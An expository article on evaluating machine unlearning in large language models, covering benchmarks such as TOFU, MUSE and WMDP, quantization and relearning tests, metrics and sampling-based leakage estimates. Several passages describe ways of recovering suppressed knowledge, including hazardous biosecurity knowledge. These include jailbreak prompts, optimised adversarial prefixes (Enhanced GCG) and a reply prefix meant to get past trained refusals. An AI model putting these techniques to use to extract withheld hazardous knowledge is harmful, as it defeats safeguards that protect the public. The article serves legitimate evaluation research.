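# Stress-testing machine unlearning: quantization, relearning, rephrased queries and a common protocol

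## What unlearning does and why a forgotten answer proves little

Machine unlearning means changing an already trained model so that it no longer holds chosen data or knowledge. The demand comes from European data-protection law, which gives people a right to the erasure of their personal data, from authors who have sued over copies of their books in training corpora, and from AI developers who worry about models that could help someone build a weapon. Deleting the material and training again from scratch is certain to work, but it is too expensive to repeat at every request for a large language model, which learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word.

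*Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) traces the field back to research that predates LLMs and aimed at exact unlearning, where the result is indistinguishable from full retraining. One scheme, SISA, splits the training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so a deletion request affects only the sub-models trained on that data. Developers have to set this up before training starts, so it can't be used on a model already in use. Work on language models has therefore mostly turned to approximate methods, which train the finished model a little further.

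### The models and the objective

The *forget set* is the data or knowledge that unlearning should remove, and the *retain set* is data whose influence on the model should survive. The *original model* still holds the forget-set knowledge (papers often call it the target model). Applying an unlearning method to it gives the *unlearned model*. The *retrained model* has learned without the forget set, and it serves as the standard of true absence. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, write the aim as

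$$m(f_{\text{unlearn}}, D) \approx m(f_{\text{retrain}}, D)$$

for any metric $m$ and any body of text $D$. So the unlearned model should score like a model that never saw the data, which is a different thing from scoring as low as possible.

Most methods pursue this aim indirectly. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, give the usual objective as

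$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\ell_f$ is a loss on the forget set $D_f$, $\ell_r$ is a loss on the retain set $D_r$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily retention counts against forgetting. The retrained model appears nowhere in the formula. Training pushes the forget-set behaviour away from what it was, and nothing in the objective marks the point at which a model that had never seen the data would sit.

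### The methods under test

The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make the correct text of the forget set less probable. On its own it tends to badly damage the model, so regularised forms add a retain term. Gradient difference trains normally on the retain set at the same time, and another variant penalises changes from the original model's predictions on that set.

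**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** treats forget-set answers as responses to avoid. Let $r$ be the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original. The loss is then

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move. The loss flattens once the answer is much less likely than it was at the start, so the updates weaken at a point where gradient ascent would keep lowering the answer's probability. **SimNPO** drops the comparison with the original model and instead divides the log-probability by the answer's length.

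**Representation misdirection (RMU)** changes a model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes between input and output. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes RMU as pushing the hidden states of forget-set text towards a fixed random vector while keeping those of retain-set text near their original values.

**Training to refuse** means training the model in the normal way on forget-set questions paired with replies such as "I do not know the answer", usually alongside retain data.

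### Four benchmarks, two starting points

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses invented facts so that the researchers control every exposure of the model to them. GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. These authors don't appear in any model's pretraining data, so the experimenter must first fine-tune a base model on all 4,000 pairs, as *ICCU* (2026) explains for its own use of the benchmark. The model must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%). Further questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general world facts test how much unlearning damages the model's other knowledge. The task is meant to represent a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and asks to be removed.

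MUSE uses longer and more natural text. Half of it is BBC news articles from after August 2023, and the other half uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and a fan encyclopedia about them as the retain set. MUSE starts from base models that had not seen the material. For the news, this is a Llama 2 model that predates the articles, and for the books, a model whose pretraining data left out the novels. Each base model is fine-tuned on the forget and retain sets together to make the original model, and separately on the retain set alone to make the retrained one. The tests check whether a model can reproduce the text word for word and answer questions about its content.

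The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) starts from an ordinary model. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions test knowledge that is close to dangerous information but not dangerous enough to withhold. Guessing gives 25%. The unlearning method uses a separate corpus instead of the questions, made up of research papers for biology and material from GitHub for cybersecurity. Two versions of the benchmark are in circulation, which matters when comparing published figures. An early text has 4,157 questions and a method called CUT, while the conference version has 3,668 questions and a method called RMU. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) treats CUT and RMU as two names for one method, but the early text describes CUT as steering hidden states along the difference between a "novice" and an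 "expert" prompt, not towards a random vector as RMU does.

The Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark, RWKU, also starts from ordinary models. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, picked 200 famous people and kept only questions that an off-the-shelf Llama 3 model could already answer. They supply the target's name but no forget or retain corpus because, they argue, real requests rarely come with a list of every training document involved. They suggest having the original model write the forget corpus. *RepSelect* (2026) departs from this setup by unlearning ten people at once from 801 of the benchmark's own passages and building a retain corpus from passages on the next ten. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does start from an ordinary model, arguing that teaching it these facts first would defeat the intent.

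Both starting points have drawbacks. With TOFU and MUSE, producing a retrained model takes only a second round of fine-tuning. With WMDP and RWKU, it would mean pretraining a large model again on a filtered corpus, so most studies use a substitute such as the 25% guessing rate. But Fan and colleagues found that the fine-tuning TOFU and MUSE require substantially reduces how well models follow instructions. The original model in those benchmarks is therefore somewhat degraded before unlearning begins, which makes any later claim about lost utility harder to interpret.

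### Removal and suppression

One of the TOFU questions is which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The original model answers historical fiction. Suppose that after unlearning it replies "I do not know the answer". The link between her name and the genre may be gone from the weights, which is *removal*. Or the link may still be there and the model has only learned to answer questions of this form with a disclaimer, which is *suppression*. Suppose the model is then asked whether someone who only enjoys stories set in the present day should buy her novels. If the fact was only suppressed, it may well come out in the answer, but if it was removed, the model can only guess.

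A low score on the forget set can mean that the model has lost the knowledge or only that it has stopped producing it, since the score records replies to one form of question. Training to refuse is the clearest example, because its loss rewards the disclaimer and has no term that acts on the stored fact. When Maini and colleagues introduced TOFU, they asked how anyone could tell that information about a person is no longer extractable if the model always abstains when asked about them. They also suspected that some methods change outputs only for questions close to those used in training. With other methods, it is less clear what happens to the stored knowledge. Gradient ascent and NPO make certain strings improbable, and RMU disturbs the hidden states that certain texts produce, but either effect could come from deleting knowledge or from blocking access to it. Li and colleagues noted that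 an unlearned model might keep hazardous knowledge and simply refuse to answer, so they examined its hidden states as well as its answers.

A model can also score low because unlearning damaged it. Lee and colleagues score answers to the news questions in MUSE from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the reference answer. On the forget set, the original model gets 63.9, the retrained model gets 33.1, and models unlearned with plain gradient ascent or plain NPO get 0. Those unlearned models also get 0 on the retain set, where the retrained model gets 55.0, so they can no longer answer questions in general. Scoring below the retrained model on the forget set is called *over-forgetting*, and here it is a sign of damage.

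A model with no knowledge of the articles can still score 33.1 because the reference answers share words with the questions, and a fluent guess will include some of them. Similarly, in TOFU, a Llama 2 model scores 0.36 out of 1 on a similar overlap measure before it is fine-tuned on the authors' details, and 0.98 afterwards. Zero is therefore the wrong target, but matching the retrained model's score does not by itself show that unlearning worked well. When Lee and colleagues combined gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, the news score came to 31.0, close to that of the retrained model, but the retain score fell by half, from 55.2 to 27.3.

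### Changing the model or the question

Since the ordinary score cannot separate these cases, researchers alter something and measure again. Such a defined change, to the unlearned model or to its input, is a *stress test*. Three scenarios account for most of the work:

- Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, for example 4 bits instead of 16, and supplies no new information, so any real knowledge that reappears must have been in the weights already.
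- Relearning trains the unlearned model a little further, on part of the forget set or on other data, to see whether forgotten knowledge returns.
- Rephrased and indirect questions leave the weights alone and ask for the same fact in other words, another format or another language.

The first broad collection of such checks appeared in February 2024, in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Lynch, Guo and colleagues surveyed earlier papers and found that most had tested little beyond basic forgetting and retention. They then examined one model, "Who's Harry Potter", which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had made in 2023 by fine-tuning Llama 2 to lose its knowledge of the novels. Eldan and Russinovich had introduced a "familiarity" score, for which GPT-4 judges how well a model continues Harry Potter passages. Lynch and colleagues found that the unlearned model scored 77%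 lower than Llama 2 on this measure. The eight checks were as follows.

1. *Other languages.* With prompts in Spanish and Russian both models did much worse, and the unlearned one stayed below the original.
2. *Jailbreak prompts*, which try to talk a model out of its restrictions, raised familiarity modestly.
3. *Context.* Putting the opening lines of the first book, or a summary, into the prompt also raised it.
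4. *Further fine-tuning* on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the series, brought the unlearned model close to the original's starting level.
5. *A different task.* On trivia questions most of the gap disappeared, and with short answers the unlearned model even beat the original.
6. *Hidden states.* Small classifiers could read off the answers to easy questions as accurately as from the original model.
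7. *A trivial rival.* Merely instructing Llama 2 to act as if it did not know Harry Potter lowered familiarity less than the unlearning had.
8. *Side effects.* Familiarity also fell in neighbouring subjects such as English mythology.

The fifth result challenges the original claim most, because it required no attack. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity score made the method look more effective than it was, since a high score requires terms specific to Harry Potter and the training had taught the model to avoid them. The fourth result is harder to interpret because eight thousand sentences from the books would teach any model something, and the experiment had no comparison model without earlier exposure to the books to show how much.

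The list did not yet include quantization. There was also no common code, so each group that wanted to repeat such checks had to write its own. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) describe a shared library, released in March 2025 and extended since. It includes the TOFU, MUSE and WMDP benchmarks, along with three stress tests: relearning, quantization and probing hidden states. They also checked the metrics themselves, using models whose knowledge they had fixed in advance.

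## Stating the claim and setting the controls

The first step in a stress test is to write down the developer's claim, because the same score can support one claim and refute another. A developer may claim that the model behaves as if it had never trained on certain records, that it lacks a capability, or that it will not reveal something in ordinary use. Researchers also define unlearning in different ways, and according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), their tests are inconsistent as a result.

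### Records, capabilities and ordinary use

A claim about records fits a request for erasure. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, distinguish exact unlearning from approximate unlearning, which aims only to reduce the statistical influence of the data. The retrained model is the standard for both, and a model can miss it by forgetting too little or too much. When Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU, gradient difference scored 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting, while the retrained model scored 0.31. Gradient difference got 0.003 on their privacy score, which is higher for models that resemble the retrained model, and it ranked last overall. It ranked first when they left privacy out of the total.

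A claim about removing a capability concerns what the model can do, regardless of which documents taught it. Fan and colleagues chose WMDP to study this kind of removal, and they contrast it with TOFU and MUSE, where the target is a set of records. A language model can infer things that no single document contains, so erasing every listed record may not remove the capability. A developer worried about weapons would call that a failure even if the model perfectly matched one retrained without those records. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues add in *From Dormant to Deleted* that it is hard to separate the biology a model should keep from the biology that helps someone build a weapon, or to find every training example behind the latter.

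The weakest claim is that the model will not reveal the material to people who use it as intended. Suppressing the material is enough to meet this claim. Feng and colleagues use the term "heuristic unlearning" for work that, like safety training, tries to make a model refuse to produce forget-set content. They list WMDP as one of the benchmarks for this work, but Fan and colleagues use it to study capability removal, so readers can't tell which claim a paper is making from its choice of benchmark alone.

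| Claim | Compare with | Tests that bear on it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as if never trained on the records | Retrained model | Quantization, relearning, tests of whether a text was in the training data | Weights; for some training-data tests, only the probabilities the model gives to words |
| Lacks the capability | Chance level, or a model that never acquired it | Rephrased and indirect questions, quantization, relearning | Questions for the first, weights for the others |
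| Does not reveal the material in ordinary use | The conditions of use the developer has promised | Rephrased questions in the formats and languages users will choose | Questions only, put to the version in service |

If users cannot train the model, a claim about ordinary use can hold even when relearning brings the knowledge back. Relearning matters once the developer publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune them. Quantization can bear on all three claims because many developers serve a quantized copy, which is then the model in ordinary use.

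Dorna and colleagues point out that an outside auditor may not have the model's weights, and they recommend stress tests for a final audit before deployment rather than for routine checks. Prompt attacks also differ in the access they require. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a testing framework for models that take images as well as text, lists one attack that only needs a conversation with the model and another that needs its gradients, which show how changes to the input would alter the output. It reports the access level and number of queries for each attack instead of pooling the results. A tester who can only question the model can detect leaked information but cannot show that the information has been removed.

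### Benign and non-benign interventions

An intervention is *benign* if it puts no forget-set knowledge back into the model. Dorna and colleagues' examples are quantization and training on data outside the forget set. A *non-benign* intervention, such as training on the forget set itself, exposes the model to the knowledge again. Fan and colleagues similarly divide further training into in-domain relearning, which uses forget-set data, and out-of-domain fine-tuning, which uses unrelated tasks such as school mathematics.

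Knowledge that reappears after a benign intervention was already in the weights, so recovery is itself evidence that unlearning did not fully remove it. But compression can shift a model's scores on all questions, so Chen and colleagues count a rise on forget-set questions as recovery only if matched control questions show no comparable change.

Recovery after a non-benign intervention is evidence of residue only if the unlearned model learns faster, or gets further, than the retrained model does from the same training, since any working model learns from the material it trains on. Chen and colleagues divide the target material into one part for training and another for measurement, so that the model never trains on the test questions. They fix the number of examples and training steps, the learning rate and the set of weights that may change, and they give the retrained model the same budget.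 They report recovery at several budgets and do not count a high score after unlimited training as evidence of residue.

### The recovered fraction

Let $s_U$, $s_R$ and $s_O$ be the forget-set scores of the unlearned, retrained and original models, on a measure where a higher score means more knowledge. All three models must first go through the same intervention. The *recovered fraction* is

$$\rho = \frac{s_U - s_R}{s_O - s_R}$$

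A value of 0 means the unlearned model scores the same as a model that never saw the data, and a value of 1 means it scores the same as the original model.

All three models need to go through the intervention because it can raise the retrained model's score too. Suppose the unlearned and retrained models both score 20 before relearning and the original scores 80. After a short round of training on part of the forget set, the unlearned model scores 50, the retrained model 45 and the original 80. The recovered fraction is 5/35, or 0.14. A tester who kept the reference scores from before relearning would get 30/60, or 0.5, and would blame the unlearning method for 25 points that the retrained model also gained.

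Dorna and colleagues use a related ratio when they check how metrics behave under relearning. They divide the retrained model's change in score by the unlearned model's change and cap the result at 1. In the example this gives 25/30, or 0.83. The ratio ignores each model's starting score, so a model that leaked from the beginning and gained little afterwards would get a high ratio. Before applying the ratio, they exclude models that a metric does not rate as unlearned.

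A negative fraction means that the unlearned model scores below the retrained one. The MUSE news scores, taken before any intervention, include two examples. The retrained model scored 33.1 and the original 63.9. Gradient ascent combined with retain-set training scored 31.0, a fraction of −0.07, and plain gradient ascent scored 0, a fraction of −1.07. The −1.07 reflects over-forgetting, not more thorough removal. The −0.07 looks nearly ideal, but that model had lost half its retain-set score, so the fraction should always be reported with a retain-set score.

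When the original and retrained models score almost the same, the denominator is tiny and the recovered fraction is useless. This happened in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, where the original model scored 0.687 and the retrained model 0.696 on a composite measure of forgetting (a higher score means less knowledge). Gradient difference scored 0.781, which would give a recovered fraction of about −9.4. A method that prunes neurons scored 0.684, which would give about 1.3, as if unlearning had added knowledge. In such cases, the tester needs a different measure or forget set, on which the two reference models' scores clearly differ. Publishing all three raw scores also lets readers see the gap.

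Damaged models are a separate problem, because a model that can hardly answer anything has little to leak. In the same comparison, gradient ascent had the highest robustness score of the ten methods, 0.881, but its utility score was 0.066, against 0.421 for the original model. Chen and colleagues suggest that its apparent robustness may partly come from its general inability to answer. When testing metrics, they exclude any model that has lost more than 20% of its utility, as do Dorna and colleagues. A similar cut-off is sensible for unlearning methods too, though the 20% figure is a convention.

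### A test with a retrained model

Siddiqui and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. Their main experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. The forget set was 500 pictures, all of aeroplanes in one version and drawn from all ten classes in another.

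They chose atypical pictures, which a classifier is likely to get right only if it has trained on them. The retrained model was already almost perfect on typical pictures, so a test would have had almost nothing to recover, and the numerator and denominator of the recovered fraction would both have been close to zero.

Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the atypical aeroplanes to around 50%, close to the retrained model's accuracy, so they had succeeded by the ordinary forget-set score. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the models further on the retain set alone. Forget-set accuracy rose to nearly 100% for models unlearned with random relabelling and two other methods, while the retrained model's accuracy did not change after the same extra training. Assuming the original model scores close to 100% on pictures it had trained on, the recovered fraction rose from about 0 to about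 1 for models unlearned with those three methods.

The recovery must depend on the unlearned models' earlier exposure to the forget-set pictures, because the retrained model had the same additional training on the retain set and did not improve. Without this control, the additional training alone could explain the recovery. The retain set contains thousands of other aeroplanes, and more training on those might teach any classifier to recognise the unusual ones.

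Siddiqui and colleagues also tested the non-benign case. They added 10 or 100 forget-set pictures to the training data and measured accuracy on the forget-set pictures they had held back. For the aeroplanes, the retrained model's accuracy rose slightly, as expected when a model learns from similar examples. With pictures from all classes, its accuracy did not rise, but many of the unlearned models again reached nearly 100%.

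Two further results affect how testers should interpret a failure to recover anything. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with pictures the models had never seen, recovery was somewhat weaker, especially when the mix contained few or no forget-set pictures. So a null result with one benign dataset does not rule out recovery with another. Quantization recovered nothing. Forget-set accuracy stayed flat as precision fell, until the models broke down at around 8 bits. At the lowest settings, forget-set accuracy was 100% in most cases, but only because the broken model classified every picture as an aeroplane. Testers can catch this error by checking accuracy on the other classes.

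These effects may not be the same size in language models, as the study covers individual pictures and small networks. Siddiqui and colleagues chose pictures partly because knowledge in a language model is harder to measure and the model's score can depend on how someone phrases the question. Studies of language models can still use the same design, in which the retrained model goes through every step that the unlearned model does.

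### When the test supplies the knowledge

Critics of relearning tests object that the test may teach the model the information it is meant to detect. Feng and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the training data come from outside the forget set. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of TOFU's invented authors, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model that could not have learned about the authors beforehand because it was released before TOFU existed. Training on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions nevertheless significantly improved its score on questions it had not been trained on.

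Feng and colleagues attribute this to accidental regularities in TOFU that let a model guess about one author from what it has learned about others. They assume the questions concern different people, but with ten questions per author, that holds only if the split keeps each author on one side. If they are right, whether training on retain-set data is benign depends on how the forget and retain sets relate to each other. Comparison with a retrained model guards against mistaking such guesses for retained knowledge, because the same training would teach it the same regularities and raise its score too. In the main test with aeroplanes, the retrained model's score did not rise.

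Prompts can carry information as well. Feng and colleagues examined Enhanced GCG, an attack that searches for a string of 100 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to place before every question. In an earlier study it brought an unlearned model to nearly 55% on the WMDP biology questions. Identifying the right option among four takes 2 bits, so for about 1,300 questions the correct answers amount to

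$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}$$

A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 can hold

$$100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}$$

The string could therefore hold all the answers the attack recovered, but this doesn't prove that it does. The attackers optimised it on fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how the answers to the others could have got into it except from the model.

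A second experiment goes further. Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it had memorised the answers, and optimised a string on that model using seven questions. They then placed the string in front of questions to the same model without the extra training, and its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can inject forget-set knowledge. The result fits that reading, but a string that merely made the model better at picking letters could produce a similar rise. Another of their results makes this alternative plausible. Enhanced GCG reached 53.9% on the biology test when they scored the letter the model favoured, and only 26.3% when they scored the answer it wrote out. (Worked examples in a prompt raise the same worry on a smaller scale.)

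One of the two principles Feng and colleagues draw from this work, *minimal information injection*, requires that a test add as little information to the model as possible. They want testers to disclose an "injection budget", such as the number of bits an attacker can put into a prompt, and to keep every attack within a fixed limit. They admit that their own measures are rough. Quantization uses no data, so it meets this principle better than the other scenarios. Relearning always adds some information, and testers can measure its effect with a matched retrained model.

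*Downstream task awareness* requires a test to cover the ways people will use the model. Feng and colleagues searched for short additions to a question that would make a model answer correctly, and compared the original model with versions unlearned by RMU and NPO. Unlearning reduced the success rate slightly when the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, and by much more when the right letter had to rank above every other token in the vocabulary. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the rate on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the original's. A paper that tested only one of these formats could therefore have reached a different conclusion depending on which it chose.

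They recommend reporting leakage for every combination of formats. They also found that knowledge tends to return after fewer examples when the relearning data have the same format as the unlearning data, so a tester who doesn't know how the developer unlearned the model may underestimate how much knowledge remains.

The two principles can conflict. Testing a wider range of tasks gives more chances to find suppressed knowledge, but also more chances to teach the model something. The written claim helps determine how far to go. A claim about ordinary use calls for many formats and little optimisation, while a claim that knowledge has been removed justifies stronger interventions, provided the control undergoes them too.

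### When there is no retrained model

When retraining is infeasible, as with WMDP, researchers use proxy measures and benchmark questions instead. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), these do not verify what has been removed from the model's internal representations.

The usual substitute for the retrained model's score is the 25% chance level, which requires no retraining. It is a reasonable target for a capability claim, since a model at chance gives no help on the questions. But it is a poor estimate of that score, because a model that had never read the hazardous papers would still know general biology and could rule out some of the options.

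Feng and colleagues quote a result whose interpretation depends on the retrained model's score, which nobody has measured. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions, and the model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9%. With chance in place of the retrained model's score, the recovered fraction is 4.9/39.4, or 0.12, which suggests a little residue. If a model trained without the hazardous papers would actually score 40%, the fraction would be −0.41, which suggests over-forgetting.

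A model can also score at chance because it has stopped working rather than because it lacks the knowledge. Fan and colleagues measured similar WMDP accuracy for models unlearned with NPO (28%) and RMU (27%), but on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the NPO model scored 46% and the RMU model 60%. When asked a WMDP question in open-ended form, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string.

The most serious limitation of using chance as a baseline is that it doesn't show how quickly a model without the knowledge would learn it during a relearning test. If an unlearned model's score rises from 27% to 45% after training on biology papers, comparing it with chance can't show whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned from the papers. A non-benign test therefore needs a second model as its control.

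A model released before the material to be forgotten existed can serve as a control. Phi-1.5 could be one for TOFU because it came out before the benchmark, and the same approach works for any material with a known date. It does not work for hazardous biology, which has been in pretraining corpora all along.

For that, the better substitute is a model pretrained from the start on a corpus from which its developers filtered out the hazardous material. Testers can quantize it, relearn it and question it just as they do the unlearned model. It will still differ from a retrained model unless its size, design and remaining training data match those of the model under test. A smaller or less capable control would learn the forget-set material more slowly for reasons unrelated to unlearning, and the unlearned model would then appear to retain knowledge it had lost. Filters also miss some hazardous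 material, and a control that has kept some of that knowledge makes the unlearned model appear to retain less than it does. One partial check is to train both models on an unrelated subject that neither knows. If they learn it at the same rate, a difference on the forget set is easier to trust.

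## Choosing a measure and checking that it can be trusted

Once the claim is written down and the control model is ready, the tester needs a score. Researchers have proposed dozens, based variously on the probability a model gives to an answer, the words it writes, or the option it picks from a list. An unlearned model can seem to have forgotten the target information on one measure but reveal much of it on another.

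### The measures in use

The examples below reuse the TOFU question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, with "She mostly writes historical fiction" as the assumed reference answer. The numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token.

**Answer probability.** The tester feeds the model the question and the reference answer, and reads off the probability of each token given the correct tokens before it. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, take the geometric mean over the answer's $T$ tokens:

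$$\text{Prob} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/T}$$

If the five words have probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 0.57. The word that carries the fact, "historical", has a probability of only 0.1, but the stock words around it raise the score. *Paraphrased probability* applies the same formula to a reworded answer, so that memorised wording counts for less.

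**ROUGE overlap.** The model writes an answer, and the score is the share of the reference's words that appear in it in the same order. If the reference is "She mostly writes historical fiction", the wrong answer "She mostly writes romantic comedies" shares three of the five words and scores 0.6. The correct answer "Her novels are historical fiction" shares two and scores 0.4. Dorna and colleagues warn of this problem in TOFU, where the reference answers are whole sentences. Most answers in the question-and-answer part of MUSE are very short, so overlap there is a better indication of whether the model gave the right fact. One variant, jailbreak ROUGE, starts the model's reply with "Sure, here is the answer:" to get past a trained refusal.

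**Truth ratio.** This compares the probability of a paraphrased correct answer with that of a similar but false one:

$$\text{Truth ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{correct}} + p_{\text{wrong}}}$$

If the correct answer has probability 0.30 and the wrong answer 0.10, the ratio is 0.75. A model with no preference gets 0.5. Unlearning that makes both answers ten times less probable lowers answer probability by a factor of ten but leaves the ratio at 0.75. Dorna and colleagues use this formula. TOFU's original takes the smaller of $p_{\text{correct}}/p_{\text{wrong}}$ and its inverse, which gives 0.33 in the example and reaches 1 when the model has no preference. Published truth ratios are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same formula. TOFU's "forget quality" is a statistical test of whether the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models follow the same distribution.

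**Extraction strength.** The tester supplies the first $k$ tokens of a text, lets the model continue, and looks for the smallest $k$ at which the model completes the rest correctly:

$$\text{Extraction strength} = 1 - \frac{k}{T}$$

Suppose a text has ten tokens and the model gets only the fourth one wrong. It must be given the first four to complete the text correctly, so its extraction strength is 0.6. *Exact memorization* is the fraction of positions at which the model's most probable token is correct, given the correct tokens before it. The same error lowers this measure only to 0.9.

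A **membership inference** attack tries to tell forget-set texts from similar texts that the model never trained on. The simplest attack uses the model's average loss on each text, assuming that training on a text lowers its loss. Suppose two forget-set texts have losses of 1.0 and 2.0, and two fresh texts have losses of 1.5 and 3.0. The forget-set text has the lower loss in three of the four possible pairs, so the attack scores 0.75. This score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the attack ranks a random forget-set text as more likely to have been trained on than a random fresh text. An AUC of 0.5 means that the attack cannot separate the two groups. Other attacks use different scores. ZLib divides the loss by the text's compressed length, Min-K averages the log-probabilities of the least probable tokens, and Min-K++ does the same after standardising the log-probabilities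 at each position.

An AUC far below 0.5 is also a leak. It means that unlearning made the forget-set texts so improbable that an attacker can pick them out by reversing the rule. Because fresh texts never match the forget set perfectly, the right target is the retrained model's AUC, and Lee, Kim and Jo include versions that score the distance from it:

$$s = 1 - \min\left(\frac{|\text{AUC}_{\text{unl}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{ret}}|}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ret}}},\, 1\right)$$

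With 0.50 for the retrained model and 0.10 for the unlearned one, $s$ is 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match.

**Multiple-choice accuracy** is the share of questions on which the model assigns the correct letter a higher probability than any of the other options. If the correct answer, B, has a probability of 0.0003 and the other letters have 0.0002 each, the question counts as correct even though the model would almost certainly write something other than one of these letters.

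**Entailment score.** The model gives a free-form answer, and a second model trained for language inference classifies whether it implies the reference answer. The score is the share of answers that do. "Her novels are historical fiction" should count but "She mostly writes romantic comedies" should not, the reverse of their ROUGE ranking. The drawback is that the score depends on the second model's accuracy.

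### Multiple choice against free answers

WMDP is a multiple-choice test, so most papers on hazardous knowledge report only accuracy. Fan and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the same questions in both multiple-choice and written-answer form. In one example they print, the original model picks the right option, and the models unlearned with NPO and RMU both pick the same wrong one. When asked to write out an answer, the NPO model produces the meaningless string mentioned earlier, and the RMU model produces a vague sentence unrelated to the question. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a single example proves little, so they also computed entailment scores over the test with three different judges.

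| Model | Smaller inference model | Larger inference model | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| DPO (prefers refusals to the right answer) | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| ELM (imitates the model prompted to act as a novice) | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The NPO and RMU models had almost the same multiple-choice accuracy, but the RMU model's free-form answers still implied the reference answer about one time in six, compared with about one time in fifty for the NPO model. With the smaller judge, the 95% intervals for these rates are 0.14 to 0.18 for RMU and 0.01 to 0.03 for NPO, so chance in the choice of questions does not explain the difference. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order.

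The scores that the models gave to the answer letters help explain the gap. According to Fan and colleagues, NPO pushed all four letters down to similarly low scores, so the highest-scoring letter carries almost no information about what the model knows. RMU left the overall pattern closer to the original model's but changed the order of the letters. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) make a related point about tests on hidden states: unlearning can lower multiple-choice accuracy just by disturbing the ranking of a few tokens at one position. A decoder trained to write full answers could still recover the content from a model that failed every question this way.

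NPO's 0.02 may reflect only damage to the model, not more removal. To check for this, Fan and colleagues use two tests of general ability that also require written output: following instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Methods like NPO lowered scores far more on these tests than on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. Fan and colleagues also put two worked examples of a short answer before each question so that formatting errors would not lower the entailment score.

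RMU's 0.16 shows that behaviour can differ even when accuracy is equal. But without a baseline from a model that never read the hazardous papers, we cannot tell from this figure how much knowledge from those papers RMU failed to remove.

Refusal training shows the opposite pattern. Fan and colleagues found that these methods do worse than the others on multiple choice, because a model trained to decline can still rank the right letter first. Their results on free answers differ widely. ELM scores 0.38 and a method that adds a term to preserve normal answers on retain data scores 0.07, but a tester who used only multiple choice would have dismissed both.

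### One answer and many

Free answers can miss knowledge the model still has, because benchmarks usually generate them by *greedy decoding*, in which the model takes the most probable token at every step. If the right answer begins with a token of probability 0.3 and a refusal begins with one of 0.6, greedy decoding gives the refusal every time. Chatbots normally draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a user who asks again may well get the answer.

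Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this by drawing $k$ answers to the same question and keeping the score of the most revealing one:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

$S_j$ is the score of answer $j$ on any measure between 0 and 1, such as ROUGE or the entailment judgement. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, and 5% of the answers to a question leak, then leak@1 is 0.05 and leak@64 is $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 0.96.

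The simplest estimate draws exactly $k$ answers and takes the maximum, but it varies a good deal from run to run. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw a larger number $n$ and average over every possible group of $k$. For scores of 0 or 1, with $c$ leaking answers among the $n$, this comes to

$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If one of four answers leaks, three of the six possible pairs contain the leak, so the estimate of leak@2 is 0.5. Around 200 answers per question reportedly give stable results.

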